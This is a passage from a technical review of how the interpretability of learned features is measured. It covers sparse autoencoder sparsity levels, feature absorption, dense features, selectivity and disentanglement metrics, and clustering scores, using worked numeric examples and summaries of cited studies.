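To see how the usual plot would rank these SAEs, the researchers built one directly from the 50 true features and limited it to five per item. Its mean squared error on 100,000 samples was 4.88, while the SAE that had learned wrong features had an error of 2.73 at the same L0 and so looks far better on the plot. Trained SAEs had lower error than the correct one whenever L0 was below 11, even at an L0 of 1, where their features bore almost no resemblance to the true ones. Researchers comparing SAEs at low L0 could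 therefore reject a training method that recovered a language model's features perfectly.

The damage is also hard to undo. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training kept many wrong features, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 ended with the right ones. This suggests that starting with too many active features is safer than starting with too few.

### Looking for the correct L0 in a language model

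Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso try to infer it from the SAE. Features that mix in the same other feature point in more similar directions than unmixed ones would. For example, if two otherwise perpendicular features both contain a third with a weight of 0.3, their cosine is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of 0. The main score, decoder pairwise cosine similarity, is the average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of feature directions in the decoder. In the model with 50 features, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

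An earlier version of the paper used a different score, the nth decoder projection. This is the nth largest dot product between the model's vectors and the SAE's feature directions, with n set so that it falls well past the active features. With clean features this value should be small, because a vector should have little overlap with features it doesn't contain. Mixing features creates spurious overlaps, which raise the value. For SAEs with about 32,000 features, an n of about 16,000 worked best.

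Neither score would detect the scrambled meanings in embedding C, whose feature directions are perpendicular and so get a perfect cosine similarity of 0.

The researchers tested both scores on Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model from Google, by training SAEs at many values of L0. As an independent check, they averaged results over more than 100 sparse probing tasks, in which a simple classifier detects a labelled concept from only a few of the SAE's features. In layer 5, the projection score rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers with 16 features did best near the same point. In layer 12, the best L0 was about 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they looked up had an L0 below 100, so many of the features people study may be mixtures.

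This evidence is stronger against a very low L0 than for any exact value. The projection score always rose at low L0, but its behaviour at high L0 varied. In a layer of another model, Llama-3.2-1b, the score had a clear minimum. In layer 5 of Gemma, it was almost flat above an L0 of 200, with its lowest point somewhere in that range. The score also hardly rose at high L0 for JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, and these SAEs still did fairly well at probing at high L0. The researchers therefore look for the bend where the score starts to climb steeply as L0 falls.

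There may also be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750 in layer 12, most overlaps were even closer to zero than at 200, but a separate group of features had large overlaps. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this L0 was too high for some features and too low for others. The choice of score also matters, since the cosine score agreed better with classifiers that used one feature, while the projection score agreed better with classifiers that used 16. The one-feature classifiers seem more relevant to readability, because a person would like each concept to have its own feature.

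Even the true L0 does not guarantee the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, of which 20 are active on average. That many features cannot all be perpendicular, as they were in the toy models in *Sparse but Wrong*, which makes them harder to recover. The SAEs had the right number of features and the right L0. Three types, including BatchTopK and JumpReLU, explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. A fourth type, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the test.

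### Absorption and splitting

The calculation with animals and dogs kept the SAE's "dog" feature fixed. If training can move that feature too, it can reach an even lower loss by keeping the "animal" feature in its correct direction and pointing the "dog" feature halfway between "animal" and "dog". Each item then needs only one feature and the reconstruction error is zero, but the "animal" feature no longer activates on any dog.

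Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption and found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. One SAE for Gemma-2-2b has a feature that seems to mean "starts with S". It is active on most tokens (words or parts of words) that begin with S, but not on "short", where a second feature that responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens is active instead. The second feature contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature, but is about five times as active, so it makes up for the missing feature almost exactly. Removing the second feature strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", but removing only the part of it outside the "starts with S" direction had no significant effect.

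Absorption improves sparsity because "short" now needs one active feature instead of two, and the reconstruction is just as good. It therefore looks like an improvement on a plot of error against L0. The tests with human judges described earlier would probably miss the problem too. A judge who sees the tokens on which the feature is most active will correctly notice that they all start with S, but won't see the exceptions. This matters most when someone wants to use a feature as a detector. For instance, a feature that seems to track deception might not activate on some kinds of deception for which the SAE has a more specific feature.

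Feature splitting is a milder problem, in which several narrower features replace a general one. In another SAE for the same model, one feature responds to tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens that start with an uppercase "L". Splitting can also leave one fewer feature active, because a single feature for "starts with lowercase l" can represent both the letter and its case, which would otherwise take two features. Someone who found only the lowercase feature might label it "starts with L" and wrongly conclude that the model ignores the letter in "London".

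To detect splitting, the researchers check whether a classifier for a letter does much better with a second feature. They do not consider splitting a serious problem, because both features are easy to identify and the finer distinction can be useful. At the extreme, though, splitting produces the SAE described in the first section, which has a separate feature for every word and none for "animal".

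Both problems became more common as L0 fell. Absorption was also more common in SAEs with more features, while hedging is worse in SAEs with fewer, so changing an SAE's size tends to replace one problem with the other. Researchers still use the first-letter tests. *Tree SAE* (2026) applies them to an SAE that arranges its features in a hierarchy.

The first-letter results complicate the case for an L0 of about 200. At low L0, these features rarely responded to a wrong letter but missed many tokens with the right one, and at high L0 the reverse was true. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first 13 layers of Gemma-2-2b, and about 50 to 100 in the later ones. The other study found the best L0 to be 200 or more in layers 5 and 12, which are both among the first 13. The two studies used different SAEs, and Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an optimal L0 from their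 figures because the results vary by letter. Still, the best L0 seems to depend on which concepts one wants to detect.

### Features that are active much of the time

A sparsity target also assumes that useful features are rarely active. Many SAEs contain dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens and sometimes on more than half. They are hard to interpret from the tokens alone, and some researchers have added penalties to remove them.

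Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features are just a by-product of training the SAE. They took an SAE for the last layer of Gemma-2-2b, found the directions of its dense features, and removed those directions from the model's vectors. A new SAE trained on what remained had far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other features, the new SAE still learned dense ones. The dense features therefore reflect something in the model. Many come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, because an SAE's features can't be negative, so it needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be either positive or negative.

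The researchers also worked out what some of these features do:

| Kind | What it follows | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph mainly before layer 10, text throughout |
| Meaningful words | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Early layers |
| Context | The current topic, which differs between texts | Middle layers |
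| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Last layer |
| Entropy | How uncertain the model's next prediction is | Last layer |

It makes sense that some of these features are dense. A model that predicts full stops always needs information about how far into a sentence it is. A penalty that forces a feature carrying this information to activate rarely could only hide the information or spread it over other features.

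However, a feature can be useful to the model without having a meaning that a person could name. One pair of context features seemed to distinguish facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test this, the researchers artificially activated such features while the model was writing, and a language model judged which side of the pair each continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs with the clearest effects, the judge rated at most about 5% of cases unclear when its examples came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

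Sun and colleagues explain less than half of the dense features and suspect that some are noisy sums of sparser ones. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of protein structure, reports that almost none of the frequently active features it examined were clearly interpretable. High density is therefore a reasonable warning sign that a feature may be hard to interpret, but it doesn't justify deleting the feature.

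### Choosing the level by another criterion

Sparsity is still useful, since the sparsity penalty is what favours embedding A over its rotation B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, places the best interpretability at an intermediate level of sparsity, because too little mixes features and too much discards information.

More sparsity can prevent hedging. In experiments where the SAE had a single feature, a strong penalty stopped it from mixing two positively correlated features, because the mixture would have been active slightly more often than the correct feature. The penalty did not help when the features were negatively correlated or when one occurred only together with the other, because mixing them did not make the SAE's feature more active.

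Researchers therefore have to choose the level of sparsity using some other measurement, such as probing with labelled concepts or tests with people. In *MedSAE* (2025), which used medical images, features were generally more specific to one class of image in SAEs that better balanced sparsity and reconstruction, but they became less specific again below a certain L0. A researcher with image-class labels could choose the L0 at which specificity peaks.

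Karvonen and colleagues similarly call the curve of sparsity against fidelity "necessary but not sufficient" in SAEBench. Their main example is the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested subsets of its features to each reconstruct the input on their own. It did slightly worse than other types on the curve but much better on tests of whether it separates concepts. However, Chanin's audit casts doubt on some of the benchmark's scores.

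Results on artificial data are similar. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generated vectors from 16,384 known features, with an average of 34 active per vector. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs, which select their active features one at a time, reconstructed the vectors well without learning the true features.

I would qualify the word "necessary", because the SAE built from the true features in the 50-feature experiment also reconstructed poorly below the true L0. Good reconstruction is a fair requirement only if the SAE can use enough features to achieve it. When it can, a large error shows that the SAE has missed something.

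An L0 of 200 is far above the roughly ten features per item that Guillot and colleagues suggest. But someone could train an SAE at the L0 that gives the cleanest features and then show only the ten strongest for each item, as they did with word embeddings.

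## Selectivity: whether a feature responds to one concept

A rarely active feature can still respond to unrelated things, such as cat and bus in the first column of embedding C. In a larger table, a feature might be active for 1% of items, half about baking and half about tax law. Its column would be just as sparse as that of a feature active for 1% of items, all about baking.

Selectivity is the degree to which a feature responds to one concept and not to others. Measuring it requires labelled items, such as words sorted into categories or photographs marked with the objects in them. People usually supply the labels, so selectivity scores draw on human understanding even though nobody judges the features themselves. This is why selectivity scores can distinguish A from C, while measures of dimensionality and sparsity can't.

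### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a simple index from neuroscience. A program averages the feature's values within each class of items. If μ₁ is the highest of these averages and μ₂ is the mean of all the others, then

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

The first column of A averages 0.9 for animals and 0 for vehicles and fruit, so its index is 1. The first column of C averages 0.5 for animals, 0.4 for vehicles and 0 for fruit. The mean of the vehicle and fruit averages is 0.2, so the index is (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.43.

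The index works only if values are never negative, which was true of the networks that Morcos and colleagues studied because ReLU removes negative values. For example, B's first column averages −0.3 for animals and 0.6 for both vehicles and fruit, so its index is 0.6, higher than C's. Reversing the column's sign changes the index to −3, even though all distances stay the same and the column is just as easy to read. One remedy is to treat the positive and negative halves of a column as two features. The positive half of B's first column then scores 0.33, and the negative half, which is active only for animals, scores 1.

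The index also depends on the number of classes. Because μ₂ is an average over all the remaining classes, a second strong response hardly raises it when there are many of them. A feature that responds equally to two of K classes and to nothing else scores (K − 2)/K. Its score is 0.33 for three classes, 0.8 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small images), and 0.998 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A high index on ImageNet therefore doesn't rule out a polysemantic feature. Morcos and colleagues point out another limitation, that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score.

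### Checking columns against word lists

The interpretability score that Şenel and colleagues introduced with their 110 word categories uses only the ranking of words in a column, so negative values cause no trouble. For a category with n words, a program takes the λn highest words in the column, where λ sets how lenient the score is, and calculates

score = 100 × (number of category words among them) / n

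As in the version in the dimensionality section, a column's score is its best result across all categories and both ends of the ranking, and the embedding's score is the average of its columns' scores.

With λ = 1 and the two-word category "animal", the program checks the top two words in the first column. In A these are cat and dog, which gives 100. In C they are cat and bus, which gives 50. In B they are car and apple, but the bottom two are cat and dog, so B's first column also scores 100. This happens because, with only three categories, one end of each column is left with a single category. Ties at the bottom of a sparse column can also raise its score. Four words tie at zero in C's first column, and if the program picked apple and pear as the lowest two, C would score 100 as well. For sparse, non-negative tables, it makes more sense to count only the top words.

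Şenel and colleagues recommend λ = 5. Their categories have 91 words on average, so the program typically checks the top 455 of 50,000 words. About 0.9% of a category's words should fall in that group by chance, but a table of random numbers scored 5.1 because the program keeps the best of 220 comparisons, and some will be high by chance. GloVe scored 12.0, not far above the random table. The scores reported earlier are higher because that version is more lenient. The researchers also built a table with one column per category from weighted combinations of GloVe's columns, and it scored 71.3.

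The last table shows how much the score depends on the list of categories. When the researchers scored the same table against 30 randomly chosen categories instead of all 110, its score fell to 38.9, because most of its columns stood for concepts no longer on the list. GloVe's score fell much less in absolute terms, from 12.0 to 8.4, so the gap between the two tables shrank by about half.

### Network Dissection

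For image networks, the labels can show where in a picture a concept appears. For *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled Broden, a collection of photographs with labels for nearly 1,200 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. People had outlined many of these concepts pixel by pixel.

For each unit, a program finds the threshold that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of image locations. It then enlarges the unit's map to the size of the photograph and marks the area above the threshold. The score for a concept, called intersection over union, is the number of pixels that belong to both the marked area and the concept, divided by the number that belong to either, with both counts summed over the collection. If a unit marks 100 pixels, lamps cover 300, and 60 pixels are in both, the score for "lamp" is 60/340, or 0.18. A unit counts as a detector for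 its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector.

Fixing the marked area at 0.5% of the pixels limits how high the score can go, so a threshold of 0.04 is less lenient than it looks. If a concept fills 5% of the pixels, a unit can mark only about a tenth of it, so even a perfect detector scores roughly 0.1. A low score may just mean that the concept is common.

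Bau and colleagues checked the labels for AlexNet, an early image network, by showing online workers 15 images per unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and asking whether the label described most of them. They counted only units that people had found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer, workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, compared with 82% of the human ones, because Broden's colours and textures could describe only a minority of the units there. As with the word lists, the method misses any concept that is not in the collection.

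They also ran the step from A to B at full size. After they randomly rotated the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 80% fewer concepts had a detector. The rotation destroyed no information, since a network that undid it would classify every image exactly as before. The result supports Elhage and colleagues' view that the neuron axes of such networks are special. It also shows that we can't judge how readable a layer's units are from how well the layer separates classes.

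### Disentanglement

A concept and a feature can fail to match in two ways, and both occur in the GloVe table of Şenel and colleagues. One column mixed several concepts, responding to housing, rooms and sciences. Information about animals was spread over many columns, so no single column was enough to identify animals.

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, score these problems separately. Their metric is known as DCI, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. For each of K concepts, they train a model to predict the concept from all the features, and record how important each feature was to the prediction. Let Pᵢⱼ be the share of feature i's total importance that comes from predicting concept j. The disentanglement of feature i is

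Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

A feature's disentanglement is 1 if it helps to predict only one concept and 0 if it is equally important for all of them. If C's first column were equally important for animals and vehicles and useless for fruit, its disentanglement would be 1 − log₃ 2, or about 0.37. A feature that responds equally to two of 1,000 concepts gets 0.90, so a long list of concepts still inflates the score, but less than it inflates the class selectivity index. The overall score weights each feature by its share of the total importance, so features that predict nothing don't affect it. Completeness applies the same calculation to each concept to measure whether one feature is enough to predict it. Informativeness is the prediction error.

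The result depends on the type of prediction model. Eastwood and Williams tested several networks on computer-generated pictures of a teapot that varied in two angles and three colour components. With linear prediction models, a variational autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and regenerate images) had a disentanglement score of 0.67, and a version designed to separate the factors scored 0.66. With random forests, which can capture more complicated relationships, the scores were 0.86 and 0.90, reversing the order. *An extension of disentanglement metrics and its application to voice* (Zhang, Le Blouch and colleagues, 2023) reports that DCI and similar metrics can give scores that are too high, even on artificial data whose factors are all known.

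Using mutual information in place of the importances avoids the need to choose a prediction model. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is calculated for each pair of feature and concept. But this makes correlated concepts more of a problem. *Sparse Deepfake Detection Promotes Better Disentanglement* (Teissier, Tahon and colleagues, 2025) gives pitch and gender as an example from speech. Suppose half of the voices in a collection are high-pitched, half belong to women, and the two labels agree for 90% of voices. A feature that is active for exactly the high-pitched voices shares 1 bit of information with the pitch label and 0.53 bits with the gender label. If these are the only two concepts, its disentanglement is only 0.07, even though it responds perfectly to pitch. The original DCI would give this feature a higher disentanglement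 score if another feature tracked gender, because the model predicting gender would not need the pitch feature.

Teissier and colleagues used as their concepts the methods of producing fake speech, which they could treat as independent. They trained a detector of fake recordings and had it keep only the 50 largest values in its last layer. With 320 features in that layer, this raised completeness for each method from between 0.05 and 0.11 to about 0.2. One feature carried information about only one method. Sparsity evidently helped, but a completeness of 0.2 means that information about most methods was still spread over many features.

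Sparsity may not be the only way to get this benefit. Saget, Dugué and colleagues (2026), in *Functionnally-grounded evaluation of dimensional interpretability in sparse speaker representations*, compared many sparse autoencoders trained on speaker embeddings, which represent a person's voice characteristics. They found that sparsity and orthogonality, which discourages features from overlapping, were comparable strategies for making features interpretable. This may be because the two goals are related. If values can't be negative, two feature columns are orthogonal only if no item activates both features, so when all the columns are orthogonal, each item has at most one active feature.

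Saget and colleagues also found that MI-DCI, the version of DCI based on mutual information, agreed with typicality, a measure tied to the task of describing speakers. This is a reason to prefer MI-DCI for that task despite the problem with correlated labels. However, typicality is also a computed score, so the agreement doesn't show that people find features with high MI-DCI easier to understand.

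### Editing the image

A feature can match a label without depending on the concept. For example, a feature for water would match the label "duck" quite well. To detect such mismatches, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues changed one thing in a photograph at a time and checked whether the right features responded (*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, 2026).

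They trained SAEs on embeddings of bird photographs, which have labels for 312 attributes such as the pattern of the belly, and of everyday scenes with labels for objects. They then matched features to labels, treating each feature as simply on or off, with a standard score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the label "animal", A's first column gets 1. C's gets 0.5, because it has one hit (cat), one false alarm (bus) and one miss (dog).

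Since an SAE may split a concept over several features, Klotz and colleagues also matched labels to groups of up to three features, counting the label as present if any feature in the group was active. This suits a concept like "dog" that an SAE has split into breeds. It seems less suited to their own example, a "striped belly" split into one feature for stripes and one for bellies, because both features would have to be active. Grouping can also raise the scores of bad features. For example, combining the first and third columns of C raises the score for "animal" from 0.5 to 0.67. The researchers therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. This baseline score grows with the size of the SAE because more features produce more accidental matches.

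The editing test uses an image generator to make pairs of photographs that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a plain breast and the same bird with a spotted one. When the breast changes from plain to spotted, features matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. The test adds the average rise in the first group to the average fall in the second. For everyday scenes, the generator only removes objects.

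The matching and editing scores were both much lower for untrained SAEs and random activations than for trained SAEs. Three existing measures failed this basic test on at least one of the two collections. One of them, which measures whether items keep the same neighbours, gave an untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones.

The SAEs had between 128 and 4,096 features. On the birds, matching was best at 512 features for BatchTopK SAEs and 256 for Matryoshka SAEs, and the editing score followed a similar pattern. For TopK SAEs, matching improved up to 2,048 features, but the editing score peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, larger SAEs generally matched the labels at least as well as smaller ones, but the editing score eventually got worse for every type except Matryoshka, which did best at 2,048 features. Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate sizes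 give the best trade-off, though the best size varies with the type of SAE and the images.

The labels may explain part of this. Except for JumpReLU, the SAEs kept 32 features active per image whatever their size, so the average feature was active for 25% of images in the smallest SAE and 0.8% in the largest. The average bird attribute is present in about 10% of images. A feature that is active for 0.8% of images can't score above 0.14 for such an attribute, even if all of those images have the attribute. A list of narrower attributes might therefore favour larger SAEs.

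### Features that miss similar inputs

Larger SAEs also do worse on a test that needs no list of labels. People usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. If these texts are all about watermelons, the feature looks perfectly selective, but it may still be inactive on many other texts about watermelons. One cause is the absorption described in the last section, where a "starts with S" feature did not activate on "short".

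Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features activate on texts similar to those already known to activate them. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 short texts that activate the feature and asked for ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. They did not give the model a description of the feature, because an overly general one could lead the model to write texts that should not activate the feature.

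They applied this to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma-2-2b. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) were active for no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those for no more than a fifth. The quality of the new texts doesn't seem to explain these failures. Human judges who didn't know where each text came from rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves.

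Most features that looked interpretable were therefore reasonably sensitive, but 6% may be an underestimate because Tian and colleagues excluded about 79% of the features they sampled from this SAE. The excluded features were either rare or stopped responding when the researchers shortened their examples.

Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider in all seven types tested. This supports the case for moderate sizes because the result can't come from a list of labels that happens to suit smaller SAEs, as the test compares each feature with its own examples. Using a feature as a detector requires measuring both how often it is active without the concept and how often it misses the concept.

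### Selectivity and importance to the model

A person may find a selective feature easy to name even if the model hardly uses it. Morcos and colleagues tested whether more selective units matter more to a network by setting one unit at a time to zero and measuring how much the error increased. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. The results were similar with mutual information in place of the class selectivity index, so the index's weaknesses probably don't explain them.

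Removing single units can be misleading, however, because if several units carry the same information, removing one does little damage even when the network depends on that information. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed how selective units became during training. They added the term −α × (average selectivity) to the loss, so a positive α encourages selectivity and a negative α discourages it.

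Discouraging selectivity improved ResNet18's accuracy by more than 2% on a reduced version of ImageNet. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without any loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only about 2%. Encouraging selectivity made every network they tried less accurate. They also searched for the most selective directions they could find, in case the networks had kept their selectivity in directions between the units, as B keeps A's concepts, but selectivity had fallen there too.

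These experiments measured selectivity for whole classes, so the networks may still have relied on units that respond to simpler things, such as edges or textures. They also tested ordinary units, not SAE features. But they show that a network can classify images well with few class-selective units. Explaining a model's decisions therefore requires checking separately whether a selective feature affects them, for instance by removing it together with any other features that carry the same information.

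## Clusterability: whether items form meaningful groups

Selectivity concerns single features. Clusterability is the degree to which the items themselves form compact, separate groups. It can mean that the space contains groups at all, that a particular grouping is tight, or that the groups make sense to people, and C has the first two properties but not the third. (Researchers also speak of the clusterability of a network's weights, meaning how well its neurons divide into modules with few strong connections between them, which is a different subject.)

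### Whether the space has groups at all

Brian Hopkins and John Skellam devised a test for this in 1954 to study how plants are scattered over a piece of land. To apply it to an embedding, a program picks m items from the table and m random points in the region that the items occupy. It measures the distance u from each random point to the nearest item, and the distance w from each picked item to the nearest other item. If d is the number of dimensions, the Hopkins statistic is

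H = Σ uᵢᵈ / (Σ uᵢᵈ + Σ wᵢᵈ)

If the items are scattered at random, u and w are about the same and H is about 0.5. If the items are clumped, most random points are far from any item, while the picked items have close neighbours, so H approaches 1. Evenly spaced items give a value below 0.5. Some software leaves out the power d or reports 1 − H, so a published value is hard to interpret without its formula.

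The region the random points are drawn from matters even more. A thousand points spaced evenly around a circle have no groups, but their H is above 0.97 if the random points come from the square around the circle. A high H means that the items leave much of the region empty, and clumping is only one possible reason. Real embeddings tend to lie near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the embedding has columns, so a high H is weak evidence of groups unless the random points come from a similar surface.

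### Whether a grouping is tight

The silhouette score, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987, starts from a grouping that someone has already chosen. For each item, let a be its mean distance to the other members of its group and b its mean distance to the members of the nearest other group. The item's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score of the grouping is the average over all items. For cat in A, the only other animal is dog, so a is 0.2. Cat is 1.41 from car and 1.28 from bus, which gives a b of 1.35, and the fruits are just as far away. Its silhouette is therefore (1.35 − 0.2)/1.35, or 0.85. Dog scores 0.83, the other words repeat these two values, and the average is 0.84. B has the same score because rotation preserves distances.

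C also scores 0.84 if an algorithm finds the groups. K-means, the most common such algorithm, places K centres in the space, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. With three centres, the best grouping of C pairs cat with bus, car with pear, and apple with dog, and these pairs are as tight as those in A.

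The result is very different if people supply the groups. In C, cat is 1.28 from dog, the other animal. The nearest other group is the vehicles, at an average distance of 0.81 (bus is 0.2 away and car is 1.41). Cat's silhouette is therefore (0.81 − 1.28)/1.28, or −0.37. Dog's is −0.48, and the average over all six words is −0.42. With the true categories, the silhouette gives A and B the same high score and C a low one, as a measure of readable groups should, but this requires labels from people.

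Several choices that have nothing to do with meaning also change the score. The table shows their effect on A.

| Choice | Silhouette of A |
|---|---|
| Three groups, ordinary distance | 0.84 |
| Cosine distance instead | 1 |
| Two groups (vehicles merged with fruit) | 0.47 |
| Four groups (cat and dog separated) | 0.56 |
| Three groups, after keeping two principal axes | 0.87 |

Cosine distance ignores the lengths of vectors, so it treats cat and dog as identical. The number of groups is often unknown, and a common approach is to try several and keep the one with the highest silhouette, which gives the right answer here. (An item alone in its group scores 0 by convention.)

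Reducing the number of dimensions before scoring raises the silhouette only slightly here, but the effect can be much greater in large tables. Noise in hundreds of columns makes all distances more alike, which brings a close to b and the silhouette close to zero even for sensible categories. Removing the noisiest directions can reveal the groups. But two-dimensional mapping methods such as UMAP mainly preserve each item's nearest neighbours and can open gaps in continuous data, so a silhouette calculated on such a map partly reflects how the map was made.

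The silhouette also assumes that each item belongs to one group. "Mint" is related to herbs, coins and the condition of second-hand goods, so it would lower the score of any grouping that placed it with only one of these.

### Whether a feature's top items resemble one another

Compactness can also be used to score a single feature. A program finds the items that activate the feature most and measures how close together they are, without labels or judges.

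Xia and Zhu (2023), in *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation*, use a score of this kind called DistRatio, which other researchers had proposed in 2016. It is an automatic version of word intrusion. For each dimension, the program takes the top five words and an intruder, and calculates

ratio = (mean distance from the top words to the intruder) / (mean distance among the top words)

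DistRatio is the average over all dimensions. A value near 1 means the top words are no closer to each other than to the intruder.

The ratio depends heavily on which embedding the program takes distances from. In A's first column, cat and dog are 0.2 apart and on average 1.35 from the intruder apple, so the ratio is 6.7. In B's first column, car, apple and the intruder cat are all equally far apart, so the ratio is 1. C's first column has cat and bus at the top, also 0.2 apart, and its ratio is 6.7 as well. But if the program uses A's distances instead, cat and bus are 1.28 apart and C's ratio falls to 1.05. This kind of score can therefore detect scrambled meanings only if it uses a second embedding whose distances already make sense.

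Xia and Zhu do not say which vectors they used to compute distances. DistRatio was 0.99 for GloVe, 1.12 for the overcomplete version of GloVe and 1.25 for SPINE. For word2vec, the corresponding figures were 0.98, 1.08 and 1.28. The three methods ranked in the same order when people took SPINE's intrusion test. However, DistRatio was higher for the overcomplete GloVe vectors than for the overcomplete word2vec vectors, whereas people found 28% of the intruders with GloVe and 42% with word2vec.

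*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) defines an interpretability index for directions in image networks as the average similarity between pairs of the five images that activate a direction most. The paper tries three measures of similarity: average colour, shared class label, and LPIPS, which compares an image-recognition network's responses to the two images at several layers.

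To check LPIPS against people, they simulated the forced-choice test. Zimmermann and colleagues had published their human responses, with a confidence rating and a reaction time for each choice. For each question, the simulation compared both query images with the nine strongly activating references and chose the query with the closest match to any single reference. In the early layers of a ResNet-50, it predicted people's choices with an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did worse in later layers, where features tend to be more abstract. This validates the notion of similarity only for early layers, and it does not directly show that features with a higher index are easier for people to understand.

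Klindt and colleagues then restricted most of their analysis to an early layer. They grouped the network's responses to images with K-means and treated each group's centre as a direction. These directions scored higher on the index than single neurons and the features of a small sparse autoencoder. They also did better in simulated choices between less extreme images, a test that would be expensive to run with people. Recordings from monkey visual cortex showed a similar pattern.

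Some of this advantage may come from k-means itself, which groups images that the network responds to similarly. The images that score highest along a direction through the centre of a group will therefore tend to be similar. The researchers found a gap between clusters and neurons even in untrained networks, which have learned nothing about the content of images. The index may therefore partly measure how well a direction picks out images that look alike, whether or not the network has learned a concept.

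The Machine Interpretability Score builds on the simulated choice test. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, report that it correlates well with existing human measurements. Researchers have used it to score more than 70 million units from 835 vision models. Testing that many units on people would cost about $250 million, based on the estimate of about $3.60 per unit for GoogLeNet.

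### Clarity and Sparse CLIP

Another score, Clarity, uses a general-purpose model to measure how similar images are. It comes from SemanticLens, a tool for inspecting networks, which Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. SemanticLens collects the images that activate each neuron most, crops them to the relevant part where it can, and embeds the crops with a model such as CLIP. This gives each neuron a position in the model's embedding space, which a user can search with words.

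Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, use a version of Clarity that covers every image on which a feature is active, however weakly:

Clarity = average over features of [average cosine similarity between pairs of images that activate the feature]

This test is stricter than looking at a feature's top five or nine images. A feature counts if at least two images activate it. The image vectors come from OpenAI's original CLIP.

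Sparse CLIP is a version of CLIP whose output is already sparse, so it needs no separate autoencoder. It replaces negative outputs with zero and widens the last layer to 55,296 features. Fewer than 1% of these were active for a typical input, and average accuracy on a set of image-classification tasks was 75.6%, compared with 75.1% for the dense model. The table compares the two sparse models with two public SAEs for CLIP. The baseline row gives the dataset's score.

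| | Clarity, ImageNet | Clarity, web images |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.485 | 0.422 |
| Prisma SAE | 0.519 | 0.509 |
| Daujotas SAE | 0.521 | 0.450 |
| Sparse CLIP | 0.549 | 0.542 |
| Sparse CLIP, sparser version | 0.559 | 0.557 |

On ImageNet, the sparser version improves on the baseline by about twice as much as the SAEs do. But Clarity is biased towards narrow features. Photographs of beagles resemble each other more than photographs of animals do, so a feature for "beagle" scores higher than one for "animal", though people understand both equally well. A feature that is active only for two copies of the same photograph would score 1. The comparison would be more convincing if the features were active for similar numbers of images.

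Averaging over pairs also loses information about how the images are grouped. Suppose a feature responds equally to two unrelated subjects, and similarity is 0.8 between images of the same subject and 0.4 between images of different subjects. Its Clarity is about 0.6, the same as that of a broad feature whose images all have a similarity of 0.6, even though only the first feature is polysemantic. SemanticLens has a separate measure for polysemanticity, but Qin and colleagues do not report it alongside Clarity.

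### Similarity according to another model

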